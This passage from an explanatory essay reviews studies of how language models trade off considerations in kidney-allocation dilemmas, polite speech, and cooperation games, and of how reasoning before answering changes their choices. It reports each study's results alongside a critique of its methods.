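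The reply works much less well for the Claude models in the zero-chance game. Talk of continuing usually implies a future, but here the chance of continuing was zero, and people given the same choice ignored the talk. The reply also doesn't explain why five models gave more to someone who couldn't refuse, or why putting the cooperative option second had an effect, since the order of the options gives no information about the other player or the stakes.

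In Polachek and colleagues' experiment, the standard prompt began by telling the model to respond as if it were human. When a second version repeated this instruction near the end, seven of the ten models made higher offers in the ultimatum game. This change is even harder to defend as a use of information, because the repetition may have added emphasis but the sum, the rules and the other player were all the same.

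It is still unclear why models cooperate more with friends. Researchers could test this by removing what friendship normally implies, telling the model that the friend has already cooperated, will never learn what the player chose, and will never meet the player again. A model that cooperated only to protect the friendship would then lose that reason. A model that cares more about friends would keep cooperating, but it should stop if cooperating reduced its own payoff enough and helped the friend little enough. If a model still cooperated however much it lost and however little the friend gained, researchers could describe the friendship without the word "friend" to see whether the model was responding to the word or following a principle.

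## Do models balance several moral considerations or follow one?

Most of the games so far set a player's own payoff against one other player's, but many moral decisions involve more considerations. A doctor with one donor kidney, for example, may have to weigh one patient's youth against another's lighter drinking. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) used choices like this to compare language models with people. The team presented the study in June 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, according to a Penn State article (Fetzer, 2026). In the article, Hadi Hosseini, who led the study, says that models "fixate on a single factor, like drinking habits" where people balance several.

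Each question described two patients who needed the same kidney. According to the instructions, the one who did not get it would probably die within a year. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024 or early 2025.

In the first experiment, the patients varied in age, daily drinks and number of dependent children. The two patients differed in only one of these in nine of the 14 pairs, and in two or three in the other five. The human answers came from *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020), in which 60 people chose between the patients. Each model answered all 14 pairs 60 times.

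When patients differed only in age or drinking, the models agreed with most people and chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker. The models differed on whether to favor patients with more children. Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer children, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was inconsistent. GPT-4o and both DeepSeek models preferred patients with more children when nothing else differed, but their choices differed from most people's when age or drinking also varied.

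### Eight patients and 28 comparisons

The second experiment tested how the models combined traits, using questions from *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020). Patients were 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and either had skin cancer in remission or had no other major health problem. That makes eight possible patients and 28 pairs. Freedman and colleagues showed all 28 pairs to each of 289 people, and Dickerson and colleagues gave each model the full set 30 times.

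The table shows how people ranked the eight patients and how often each patient won when four of the models chose:

| Patient | People's ranking | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **30, light drinker, healthy** | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **30, light drinker, cancer** | 2 | 81% | 85% | 76% | 85% |
| **30, heavy drinker, healthy** | 3 | 72% | 68% | 49% | 43% |
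| **70, light drinker, healthy** | 4 | 47% | 47% | 72% | 68% |
| **30, heavy drinker, cancer** | 5 | 53% | 54% | 27% | 34% |
| **70, light drinker, cancer** | 6 | 31% | 31% | 50% | 51% |
| **70, heavy drinker, healthy** | 7 | 16% | 15% | 23% | 11% |
| **70, heavy drinker, cancer** | 8 | 0% | 0% | 4% | 7% |

Both DeepSeek models ranked all four younger patients above all four older ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B ranked all four light drinkers above all four heavy drinkers. Dickerson and colleagues say that the DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient and the other two models always chose the lighter drinker, which they compare to a lexicographic rule.

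It would be more accurate to say that these models almost always follow one rule. If DeepSeek-R1 had chosen the younger patient every time, its percentages for the four younger patients would add up to 314. They add up to 306, so it chose the older patient in about 4% of the pairs that differed in age. By the same calculation, DeepSeek-V3 broke the age rule about 3% of the time, and Llama and Gemini 2.0 Flash broke the drinking rule about 4% and 7% of the time.

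People also put age first, with one exception. They ranked a 30-year-old above a 70-year-old when the younger person was only a heavier drinker or only had cancer, but they ranked the 70-year-old higher when the 30-year-old both drank more and had cancer. The healthy 70-year-old light drinker won 56% of all comparisons, and the 30-year-old heavy drinker with cancer won 44%.

GPT-4o made a similar exception to a different priority. Among patients of the same health, it ranked older light drinkers above younger heavy drinkers, but it ranked a healthy 30-year-old heavy drinker above a 70-year-old light drinker with cancer. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked all eight patients in the same order as people. Hosseini's description therefore fits some models much better than others.

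### Do people themselves weigh the traits?

The human ranking is an average over 289 people, and, as with the invented charity group, an average can look like weighing when nobody weighs anything. Suppose everyone follows a lexicographic rule, and 45% of people choose by age, then drinking, then health. Another 35% start with drinking, then use age and health, and the remaining 20% start with health, then use age and drinking. This invented group comes remarkably close to the real results:

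| Patient | Wins in the invented group | Wins among the 289 people |
|---|---|---|
| **30, light drinker, healthy** | 100% | 94% |
| **30, light drinker, cancer** | 77% | 77% |
| **70, light drinker, healthy** | 59% | 56% |
| **30, heavy drinker, cancer** | 41% | 44% |

The group even makes the exception about the 70-year-old, because everyone who considers drinking or health first prefers that patient. Freedman and colleagues collected all 28 choices from each participant, so researchers could check whether individuals made the exception. But *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) points out that Freedman and colleagues fitted a single set of scores to everyone's combined choices.

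The same problem affects the models whose rankings looked most human. If half of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 30 runs had put age first and half had put drinking first, the four patients in the middle of the ranking would have won 57%, 57%, 43% and 43% of their comparisons. They actually won 60%, 58%, 42% and 41%, so the model's human-like ranking could come from switching between two simple rules.

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), researchers described five strategies to people who had just made kidney allocation decisions. Most said that weighting each trait was closest to what they had done, and a series of if-then rules was the second most common choice. However, people's accounts of their own decisions can be wrong.

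Dickerson and colleagues also fitted prediction programs to individuals, using 20 choices from each of 132 people to predict another 20 by the same person. A small neural network, which can add up the effects of several traits, predicted 82% of the new choices correctly. A decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions, predicted 77%. This slightly favours the view that people weigh several traits, but trees often do badly with so few examples, even when the person follows a simple rule.

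### Disagreement and indecision

In the first experiment, 17% of people's answers went against the majority answer for that pair. Each model went against its own majority answer much less often, from 0.2% of the time for Llama to 6.3% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The 17% reflects disagreement among different people, while each model's figure comes from asking that model the same questions repeatedly, so the figures aren't directly comparable. A person who answered the questions 60 times might be as consistent as Llama. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a deployed model answers many people. If hospitals all consulted the same model, its answers would replace many different views.

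That is a good reason to care about the difference, but it doesn't show that people weigh considerations and models don't. It is also debatable whether a model should copy the disagreement, since patients might reasonably object if the same facts led to different decisions by chance.

McElfresh and colleagues let a second group of 62 people express indecision by choosing to flip a coin, which they did in 275 of 930 answers (30%). Dickerson and colleagues gave the models the same option, but the models almost never used it. Even Claude 3.5 Haiku, which used it most, did so far less often than people. Replacing the coin with statements such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" and "I need more information" affected Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash somewhat, but the models still rarely chose indecision.

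Many people who flipped a coin were leaning toward one patient but preferred not to act on it. Among those who had to choose, 83% of answers went to the more popular patient. Assuming the two groups were otherwise alike, the coin-flippers would have chosen that patient about 71% of the time if forced to decide.

McElfresh and colleagues discuss several possible reasons why people might not choose between two patients. The patients may seem about equally deserving, or both may seem too deserving to turn away. Each may also be better in some respect, so neither is clearly the right choice. Moral psychologists have found that people often don't want to "play god" and would rather leave the decision to someone or something else.

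Only the first of these reasons suggests that a person has added up the considerations and found a near tie. Someone who flips a coin because each patient is better in some way may be refusing to trade one consideration against another. The models' decisiveness is therefore weak evidence that they can't weigh several considerations. A model that weighs them but gives one trait a very large weight would rarely face a near tie, so it would have little reason to use the coin.

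Models sometimes flipped a coin even when the question wasn't hard. Dickerson and colleagues normally let each model see its earlier questions and answers. When they removed this history, Gemini 1.5 Pro flipped a coin every time for two pairs of patients. The patients in each pair differed only in how much they drank, so the model had no competing considerations to balance.

### Training models on people's choices

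Dickerson and colleagues also fine-tuned four smaller open models, which means training an existing model further on new examples. They used 30 choices from each of 132 people, 3,960 in all, and tested the models on ten more from each person. One version of the data required a choice between the patients, and another also allowed a coin flip. The table shows how often the models predicted the person's answer correctly:

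| | Must choose, before | Must choose, after | Coin allowed, before | Coin allowed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 3 4B** | 54% | 69% | 41% | 57% |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 57% | 74% | 46% | 59% |
| **Qwen 3 14B** | 58% | 77% | 45% | 66% |
| **Gemma 3 27B** | 56% | 72% | 41% | 56% |

Fine-tuning clearly helped, and Qwen 3 14B did about as well as a decision tree or a small neural network trained on the same data. The models also started to flip coins, which they had never done before fine-tuning. But over 60% of their coin flips were on questions where the person had made a choice, and they did not flip on more than 75% of the questions where the person had flipped.

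Some of these errors were unavoidable because the models' input described the two patients but not the person deciding, so the models couldn't distinguish someone who flips coins often from someone who never does. When Dickerson and colleagues fitted a small network to each person separately, it predicted 76% of answers in the coin version, compared with 67% for a network trained on everyone's choices. The missed coin flips therefore partly reflect differences between people, not just a failure to recognise hard cases.

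Showing larger models a person's earlier choices didn't help much, however. The researchers gave eight of them 20 choices and asked them to predict the person's next 20. When the person had to choose between the patients, only Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by more than two percentage points, from 58% to 64%. The small networks reached 82% from the same 20 examples, so the examples contained information about each person's priorities that the language models failed to use.

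### Honesty against kindness

The strongest evidence that models can balance considerations comes from a different kind of decision, choosing what to say about a friend's cake, poem or presentation. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked models what a speaker should say, given the speaker's real opinion, from one to five stars, and eight possible remarks, such as "not amazing". They tested Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 Flash, ChatGPT-4o and o4-mini.

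Murthy and colleagues described the choices with a formula that psychologists had developed for polite speech:

value of a remark = a × informativeness + b × kindness + c × impression

The weights a, b and c add up to one. Informativeness is the logarithm of the probability that the listener works out the true rating. Kindness is the average rating the listener would infer, because people like to hear that their cake is good. The third part measures how well the remark gives the impression the speaker wants to make, such as being mainly honest or mainly kind. Under the formula, the speaker makes better remarks more often but doesn't always make the best one.

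An invented example with a one-star cake shows how the trade-off works. Suppose a listener who hears "terrible" infers one star with a probability of 80%, and 1.2 stars on average. For "not amazing", the figures are 25% and 2.5 stars, and for "amazing" they are 1% and 4.8 stars. Leaving out the speaker's impression, the values are:

| Weight on informativeness | "Terrible" | "Not amazing" | "Amazing" |
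|---|---|---|---|
| **0.8** | **0.06** | −0.61 | −2.72 |
| **0.5** | 0.49 | **0.56** | 0.10 |
| **0.2** | 0.92 | 1.72 | **2.92** |

A speaker who mainly wants to inform the listener says "terrible", and one who mainly wants to be kind says "amazing". A speaker who cares equally about both says "not amazing", which is the best remark only for a speaker who trades off the two goals.

The human baseline came from a 2020 experiment in which Yoon and colleagues asked people to be informative, kind, or both. People trying to be both used more indirect remarks, such as "not amazing" for a one-star cake. The formula also estimates the mix of kindness and informativeness that speakers wanted to project, from 0 (only kindness) to 1 (only informativeness). The estimate was 0.49 for people trying to be informative, 0.37 for those trying to be kind, and 0.36 for those trying to be both.

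Murthy and colleagues gave the models the same three goals. When told to be informative, the models put more weight on informativeness and projected a much more informative mixture. When told to be kind, they did the opposite, and also put more weight on the impression they made. When told to be both, they projected a more balanced mixture than with no goal. All three model families changed in the same directions, but by more than people did.

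Murthy and colleagues also fitted the formula to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B at several points during preference training. Most of the change in the fitted weights came in the first quarter of training. The original model seemed to affect the weights more than the choice of preference data did, so models trained on the same preferences can still have different weights.

This study has an advantage over the kidney experiment because the true rating took five values, so a single set of weights had to account for remarks about cakes ranging from terrible to excellent. The formula also predicted held-out responses with an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for random weights.

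But random weights are easy to beat, and Murthy and colleagues didn't compare the formula with a rule that used only informativeness or only kindness. When they instructed the model to be informative or kind, they also told it to pursue that goal "rather than" the other, so a model that could follow only one consideration would have changed its answers too. The instruction to do both is a better test, but a model that was blunt half the time and flattering the other half could still look balanced on average. Researchers would need to check how often it chose a remark like "not amazing". Since that phrase is a familiar way to soften criticism, a model could also have learned it without comparing honesty and kindness.

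### Extreme weights or no trade-off?

As noted earlier, very lopsided weights can give the same answers as a lexicographic rule. Suppose each patient loses points for being 70, drinking heavily or having cancer, and the patient who loses fewer points gets the kidney. These numbers reproduce the rankings in the kidney experiment exactly:

| | Being 70 | Heavy drinking | Cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 4 | 3 | 2 |
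| **GPT-4o** | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| **Both DeepSeek models** | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B** | 4 | 7 | 2 |

Changing only the points for age to 6 turns the human ranking into DeepSeek's. Drinking and cancer together then cannot outweigh a difference in age, so the younger patient always ranks higher. More answers to the same 28 questions would not show whether DeepSeek used these weights or a lexicographic rule, which compares age first and uses the other traits only to break ties, because each trait had only two values.

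Changing the size of the differences would help show whether a model weighs age against other considerations or always decides by age first. If a 40-year age difference counts for 6 points and each year counts equally, a ten-year difference counts for 1.5. DeepSeek should then choose a healthy 40-year-old over a 30-year-old with cancer, provided they drink the same amount. A model that always decided by age first would still choose the 30-year-old.

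The 14 pairs in the first experiment include a rough version of this test. One pair compared a 90-year-old who didn't drink with a 32-year-old who had two drinks a day. All nine models chose the 32-year-old, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama, which had consistently favoured lighter drinkers in the other experiment. Gemini 2.0 Flash also usually chose a patient who had one more drink a day and one more child. DeepSeek-R1 chose a 32-year-old with two children over a childless 18-year-old 35% of the time, while DeepSeek-V3 never did. So for three of these four models, the trait that usually decided the choice didn't always do so.

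Fixed weights don't explain everything either. A model may have no settled priorities and take them partly from the conversation. Gemini 2.0 Flash changed its answer about the 90-year-old when the questions came in a different order. When Dickerson and colleagues stopped showing the models their earlier answers, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku switched from putting drinking first to putting age first, while Llama and Gemini 1.5 Pro no longer consistently put either one first. If a young heavy drinker and an old light drinker were equally healthy, these last two models chose whichever one the question called Patient A.

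To tell these possibilities apart, researchers could ask each question in a new conversation, swap the patients' positions, and gradually narrow the age gap while keeping the other differences fixed. A model with extreme weights should eventually switch its choice, and it should switch at a larger age gap if the other patient has a bigger advantage in health. A model that treats small age gaps as ties would switch at the same gap regardless of that advantage. One that looks at age first and counts every difference would never switch, and one without settled priorities would switch at different gaps when the same question was asked in another form.

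A model that never switched from the youngest patient might still be able to make trade-offs, because it could weigh age too heavily for any difference the researchers tested to outweigh it. They could check by telling the model how much each factor counts, for example that ten years of age count as much as one drink a day. If it then chose correctly between new patients, it would have the ability but not use it by default. If it understood the instruction and could do the arithmetic, but still chose the youngest patient every time, the better explanation would be that it cannot make trade-offs.

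## Does reasoning before answering replace the shortcut?

A model that writes out its reasoning before answering can compare costs and benefits that it may skip when answering quickly. Research on people suggests how this could change the model's choices in social dilemmas, and in which games.

### Habit and deliberation in people

In 2012, David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported that people who decided quickly in a public goods game contributed more, whether they did so on their own or because the researchers made them. Rand and colleagues explained such results with the social heuristics hypothesis. Cooperation usually benefits people in daily life because they meet again and hear about each other, so it becomes a habit. They bring the habit into the laboratory, even though a one-shot anonymous game doesn't reward it in this way. Those who stop to think notice the difference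 and may keep their money.

On this account, deliberation should reduce cooperation only where cooperating can't benefit the person doing it. Rand's 2016 meta-analysis, *Cooperation, Fast and Slow*, found this pattern across 67 studies. People whom experimenters pushed towards intuition cooperated about 17% more than others in games where cooperating could never benefit them, but no more than others in games where it could.

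The effect is disputed, however. In 2017, 21 laboratories repeated one of the original experiments. Across all participants, people told to hurry contributed almost the same amount as people told to wait. The original study had counted only people who kept to the time limits, and by that method the hurried group contributed about 10 percentage points more. But that method excluded about two-thirds of the people told to hurry, because they were too slow, and those who remained may have been more generous to begin with. The hypothesis is still useful for studying language models, because it predicts when deliberation should change a choice.

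### The same games with and without reasoning

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) first gave GPT-4o a one-shot public goods game. Each of four players has 100 points and either keeps them or puts them all into a pool, which the experimenters double and share equally among the four. Each contribution therefore returns 50 points to every player, so the contributor loses 50 overall and the other three gain 50 each.

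GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly. When it had to write five or six reasoning steps first, cooperation fell by about 60%, and with fifteen steps the cooperation rate was 33%. Asking the model to reconsider its first answer had a similar effect.

Li and Shirado then ran six games on five pairs of models, one with reasoning and one without. In the ultimatum game, the model stated the smallest offer out of 100 points that it would accept. In second-party punishment, the model had given its partner 50 points and received nothing. In third-party punishment, it saw one player take points from another. Punishing cost the model 6 points and removed 30 from the offender. Each cell gives the result without reasoning and then with it:

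| | GPT-4o → o1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dictator game, share given** | 50% → 42% | 47% → 30% | 49% → 28% | 41% → 32% | 50% → 10% |
| **Prisoner's dilemma, cooperated** | 95% → 16% | 96% → 3% | 3% → 0% | 100% → 96% | 100% → 0% |
| **Public goods, contributed** | 96% → 20% | 100% → 2% | 23% → 0% | 99% → 93% | 64% → 0% |
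| **Ultimatum, lowest offer accepted** | 10 → 7 | 9 → 8 | 10 → 22 | 20 → 22 | 28 → 21 |
| **Second-party, punished** | 13% → 4% | 100% → 74% | 90% → 79% | 92% → 74% | 96% → 57% |
| **Third-party, punished** | 98% → 59% | 100% → 81% | 95% → 100% | 97% → 100% | 100% → 59% |

Models cooperated less with reasoning in all fifteen comparisons, though sometimes only slightly. The effect on punishment was less consistent. DeepSeek-R1 and Claude with reasoning punished slightly more than their non-reasoning counterparts in the third-party game and demanded higher offers in the ultimatum game.

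The Claude and Qwen columns give the cleanest comparison because each shows the same model with reasoning off and on, while GPT-4o and o1 may differ in other ways. Reasoning lowered cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by 4 percentage points for Claude and by 100 for Qwen3, so it does not lead every model to the same answer.

The order of the options may have inflated cooperation when models answered without reasoning. In every game with two options, cooperating or punishing was Option A. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) found that models answering with a single letter favoured A, even when their own information about the opponent pointed to B. Option order can't be the whole explanation, since DeepSeek-V3 nearly always chose B in the prisoner's dilemma, and giving also fell with reasoning in the dictator game, which has no lettered options.

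In the dictator game, reasoning brought all five models closer to the human average of 20 to 28%. o1 gave 42% on average, but it gave nothing in 16% of trials, so its other gifts averaged half. The published spread of its gifts also matches a mixture of nothing and half. Reasoning seems to have made o1 switch between two simple rules rather than settle on an amount in between. In contrast, the gifts from DeepSeek-R1 and Claude clustered around their averages.

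Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o and o1 play ten rounds of the public goods game in groups of four. If everyone had always contributed, a group would have gained 4,000 points over what its members started with. All-GPT-4o groups gained 3,932 points and all-o1 groups gained 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o in the early rounds by keeping its points while GPT-4o contributed. GPT-4o then contributed less, and o1 contributed slightly more. In groups with two of each, cooperation started at about 58% and settled below 50%.

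### Weighing, or another fixed rule?

Reasoning models may cooperate less because they weigh the payoffs and find the loss too large, or because they recognise a textbook game and give the textbook answer, which is to defect. In Li and Shirado's public goods game, a player who contributes loses 50 points and gives the others 150, so contributing is worthwhile if the weight on the others' payoffs, w, is above 0.33. A model that weighs the payoffs with a w of 0.2 keeps its points, as does a model that recognises the game and defects.

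Changing the multiplier on the pool would separate them:

| Pool multiplied by | Contributing 100 points | Others gain | Selfish calculator | Weigher with w = 0.2 | "Recognise the game, then defect" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1.2** | Costs 70 | 90 | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| **2** | Costs 50 | 150 | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| **3** | Costs 25 | 225 | Keeps | Contributes | Keeps |
| **5** | Earns 25 | 375 | Contributes | Contributes | Keeps |

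When the multiplier is 5, contributing makes everyone better off, including the contributor, so the game is no longer a social dilemma. A model that still kept its points would be responding to how the game looks rather than to its payoffs.

Li and Shirado varied how many points o1 started with, but not the multiplier. They found that o1 cooperated somewhat more when it started with more points. In the preprint of their study, they cite this and o1's response to other players as signs that reasoning models do not defect unconditionally. That seems right, but a larger endowment doesn't change how much the others gain for each point a player gives up, so this result can't show whether o1 compares their gain with its own loss.

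One of GPT-4o's reasoning traces suggests that reasoning may have changed the model's goal. Its five steps ended with accounting for uncertainty and maximising self-interest, although the prompt hadn't told it to maximise its points. Texts about such games usually assume that players want to do this, and a model that reasons in the style of those texts may adopt that goal too. If so, reasoning replaced a generous default with a selfish one, and the model then did the arithmetic correctly. The format may also contribute, since the newer models discussed earlier moved towards the selfish answer when researchers reduced a story to a table of numbers.

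A rule of maximising one's own points doesn't fit every result, though. DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma or the public goods game, but it always paid to punish a player who had taken points from someone else, which earned it nothing. In the earlier experiment on paying to punish unfair splits, o3-mini punished less as the price rose, so at least one reasoning model responds to the cost of a social choice.

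The evidence on cooperation is less favourable. In the experiment that varied the chance of another round, o1 and DeepSeek-R1 hardly cooperated even when another round was likely. The social heuristics hypothesis predicts that reasoning adapts to the situation, so they should have cooperated more in that case, as people did.

### Clear numbers and induced emotions

Reasoning makes some choices more sensitive to what is at stake. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' choices were consistent, for example whether a single ranking of the options could explain them. Models from several families were more consistent when they reasoned first.

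The researchers then offered Qwen3-4B, a small model, a series of choices between a guaranteed sum and a gamble. A 10% chance of $100 is worth $10 on average, so someone interested only in the average would take the gamble over a guaranteed $5 but not over a guaranteed $15. When it reasoned before answering, Qwen3-4B switched between the gamble and the guaranteed sum almost exactly where the two were worth the same on average. Li and Shirado's games don't include this kind of test.

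The test is easier than a social dilemma, however, because only one person's money is at stake, so the model doesn't have to decide how much anyone else's interests count. People also typically dislike a loss more than they like a gain of the same size, but Qwen3-4B showed little sign of this.

Qwen3-4B did worse when the right calculation was less obvious. In choices between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later, it required less extra money for longer waits, while the larger Qwen3-8B correctly required more. Qwen3-4B also set a lower price for selling an object than for buying it, the opposite of what people usually do.

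Tak and colleagues then induced emotions, either by telling the model in the prompt that it felt an emotion or by steering its activations. With fear in the prompt, Qwen3-4B almost never gambled, however good the odds. With anger, it took gambles that would lose money on average. Steering had milder effects, and the model still gambled more as the gamble became more valuable.

In the paper's example of a fear prompt, the model calculates that the gamble is worth more, then declines it because the user wants it to show fear. As with the earlier emotional prompts, the model may be following an instruction to act afraid. Even if it is, reasoning did not prevent one word in the prompt from overriding the value it had calculated.

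The same happened to some social choices, usually in the direction found in people. Sadness and disgust made the model reject more unfair offers in the ultimatum game, and sadness made it give more in the dictator game. Tak and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more sensitive to induced emotion, whereas without reasoning, emotional prompts often change little beyond style. Their detailed results come from a model with only four billion parameters, so a large current model might react more or less strongly.

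### When cooperation pays later

Repeated games test the other half of the social heuristics hypothesis, because a player who thinks ahead in them often has a selfish reason to cooperate. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) had small open models play 30-round prisoner's dilemmas with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Three were reasoning models (Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and a 7B version of DeepSeek-R1), and two were not (Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B). The researchers prompted each model to maximise its total score.

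The opponents were programs that chose randomly whether to cooperate or defect, with probabilities that depended on the previous round. Generous programs always cooperated if the other player had just cooperated, and sometimes cooperated even after the other player defected. Extortionate programs defected every time the other player had just defected, and sometimes after the other player cooperated.

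Qwen3-8B often reasoned as follows. If the opponent cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 3p, and defecting earns 5p + (1 − p), or 4p + 1. The second figure is always larger, so it is better to defect. This is correct for a single round but ignores how defecting now changes the opponent's next move. The programs' published probabilities give these expected totals over 30 rounds:

| Opponent | Always cooperate | Always defect |
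|---|---|---|
| **Strongly generous** | 90 | 69 |
| **Strongly extortionate** | 55 | 30 |

Against the extortionate program, always cooperating earns a player more than always defecting, although the program gains much more from that cooperation. The reasoning models' games against it mostly ended up near mutual defection, so the models earned less than they could have. At least for Qwen3-8B, the written calculation suggests a simple cause, which is that the model reasoned about one round when the game had 30. The models could instead have been resisting extortion, as people do even when they earn less by it.

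Jung and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence to the prompt reminding the model that the best choice for a single round may not give the highest total over the whole game. Before the reminder, Qwen3-8B cooperated 53 percentage points more with generous programs than with extortionate ones. Afterwards the difference was 80 points, and cooperation with the generous programs stayed high. The payoffs had not changed, so the model could already take the future into account but often didn't. The reminder hardly affected Llama-3.1-8B, which had cooperated slightly more with extortionate programs than with generous ones. Qwen3-8B was the only reasoning model given the reminder.

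A model's partners also affect how much it cooperates. Jung and colleagues formed groups of five copies of the same model, in which every pair played ten rounds. In some groups, they told two of the five to keep cooperating and to forgive occasional defections. Cooperation among the other three rose by 14 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 12 for the DeepSeek model, barely changed for Olmo, and fell by 12 points for Llama and 9 for Gemma. Two of the three reasoning models therefore cooperated more when they had cooperative partners, as o1 did when playing with GPT-4o, which would not have happened if they had simply recognised the game and defected.

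A long record of past rounds can instead reduce cooperation. In *The Memory Curse*, seven open models played four games for up to 500 rounds against copies of themselves. The models were told that another round was very likely. The researchers varied how many past rounds the models could see. Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. Gemma-3-12B, for example, cooperated 51% of the time in the trust game when it could see two rounds and 10% when it could see 80.

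Reasoning before answering often made the loss of cooperation worse. The largest difference was for Llama-3.3-70B in one of four games. With an 80-round history, it always cooperated when it answered directly, but only 7% of the time when it reasoned first. In the other three games, it always cooperated with the same length of history even when it reasoned. For GPT-OSS-20B in the prisoner's dilemma, reasoning made hardly any difference, and cooperation collapsed with or without it.

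The content of the history caused more of the trouble than its length. When the researchers replaced 78 of the 80 rounds with invented records of mutual cooperation, the models cooperated much more. A sensible player would also trust a partner with a better record, so this reaction isn't a fault in itself. But letting old defections rule out cooperation for hundreds of rounds looks like a mistake, since both players would gain by starting again. In their reasoning, the models that kept cooperating wrote more about the long term, while the others often focused on past defections.

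To test whether this language mattered, the researchers trained Mistral-7B on reasoning about the long term from the public goods game only. With an 80-round history, its cooperation then rose from 50% to almost 100% in that game and from 35% to 100% in the trust game, which it had not been trained on. But 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate rather than to think ahead. Near-perfect cooperation at every history length would fit either explanation. Pairing the model with an opponent that always defects would help distinguish them, because a model that thinks ahead would soon stop cooperating.

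### Knowing the opponent without using it

Reasoning should help most when a model already has the information it needs but doesn't use it. Sobotka and colleagues looked for such cases in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played repeated two-option games against an opponent that chose each option with a fixed probability. The models saw the payoffs and all previous moves, and answered with one letter and no written reasoning.

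The researchers used probes to estimate, from each model's activations, what it had inferred about its opponent, then calculated which option would earn the most if that inference were right. Choosing that option would have raised the model's expected payoff in about 95% of games. Llama's own choices achieved only 34% of the possible improvement over choosing at random. Choosing the calculated option instead would have achieved 96% of the remaining improvement.

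When the researchers asked the models directly about the opponent, the estimates they gave would also have supported better choices than the ones they made, so the gap isn't just a result of probes finding information that a model never uses. Concern for the opponent is not a good explanation either, because the researchers told the models in the prompt that every player wanted to maximise their own points.

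The missing step is a short calculation of each option's average payoff, given how often the opponent makes each move. Written reasoning lets a model do this calculation, and Qwen3-4B did something very similar with the gambles. Stating the decoded inference in the prompt changed the models' choices a great deal but did not consistently raise their payoffs. Sobotka and colleagues found that in GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model, the gap largely closed in games with two options but reopened in games with three.

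Together with the results from the repeated games, this suggests that reasoning helps when the prompt gives the relevant amounts and the model only has to combine them, but helps less when the model must first work out what to calculate. In the prisoner's dilemma, Qwen3-8B did its sums correctly but still needed a reminder that there would be more rounds.

### Weighing in written moral reasoning

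Moral dilemmas rarely come with amounts to combine, so a model has to find the considerations as well as weigh them. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) scores these steps separately on 1,000 dilemmas, such as whether to force down a bad meal that a friend has made to show they care. For each dilemma, experts in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria describing what good reasoning should do or which mistakes it should avoid. Another language model checks the tested model's reasoning against these criteria.

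The criteria fall into five groups. These are the average shares that 14 reasoning models satisfied in the reasoning they produced before answering:

| Part of the reasoning | Criteria satisfied |
|---|---|
| **Avoiding harmful or illegal advice** | 81% |
| **Setting out the reasoning clearly** | 54% |
| **Identifying the relevant considerations** | 53% |
| **Helping the person decide what to do** | 50% |
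| **Weighing the considerations against each other** | 48% |

Weighing scored lowest, by a small margin. The paper's text gives a lower average of 41.5%, which doesn't match the individual models' scores, ranging from 27% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 65% for Qwen3-235B. Part of that range may come from what the researchers could see, since companies such as Google and OpenAI tend to publish summaries of their models' reasoning. A summary can easily leave out a trade-off in the full reasoning.

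Low scores also don't necessarily mean poor reasoning. When philosophers aimed to write high-quality answers to 30 of the dilemmas, their overall scores averaged only 0.53 and 0.55, where a perfect answer gets 1. Someone can reason well about a dilemma without making every point on another expert's list.

Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that many criteria were too specific. They had GPT-5.4 check all 11,450 criteria for the 500 public dilemmas against the benchmark's own rule that a criterion should describe what most good answers would include. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote 44% of the criteria. The average score of 13 models' final answers then rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

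The objection is fair, but making criteria more general also makes them easier to meet. With the rewritten criteria, Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0, close to the 91.8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model. Either small models reason about these dilemmas nearly as well as large ones, or the new criteria no longer detect the differences between them. The benchmark's creators scored deliberately weak answers with the original criteria. Doing the same with the new criteria would help show which explanation is right.

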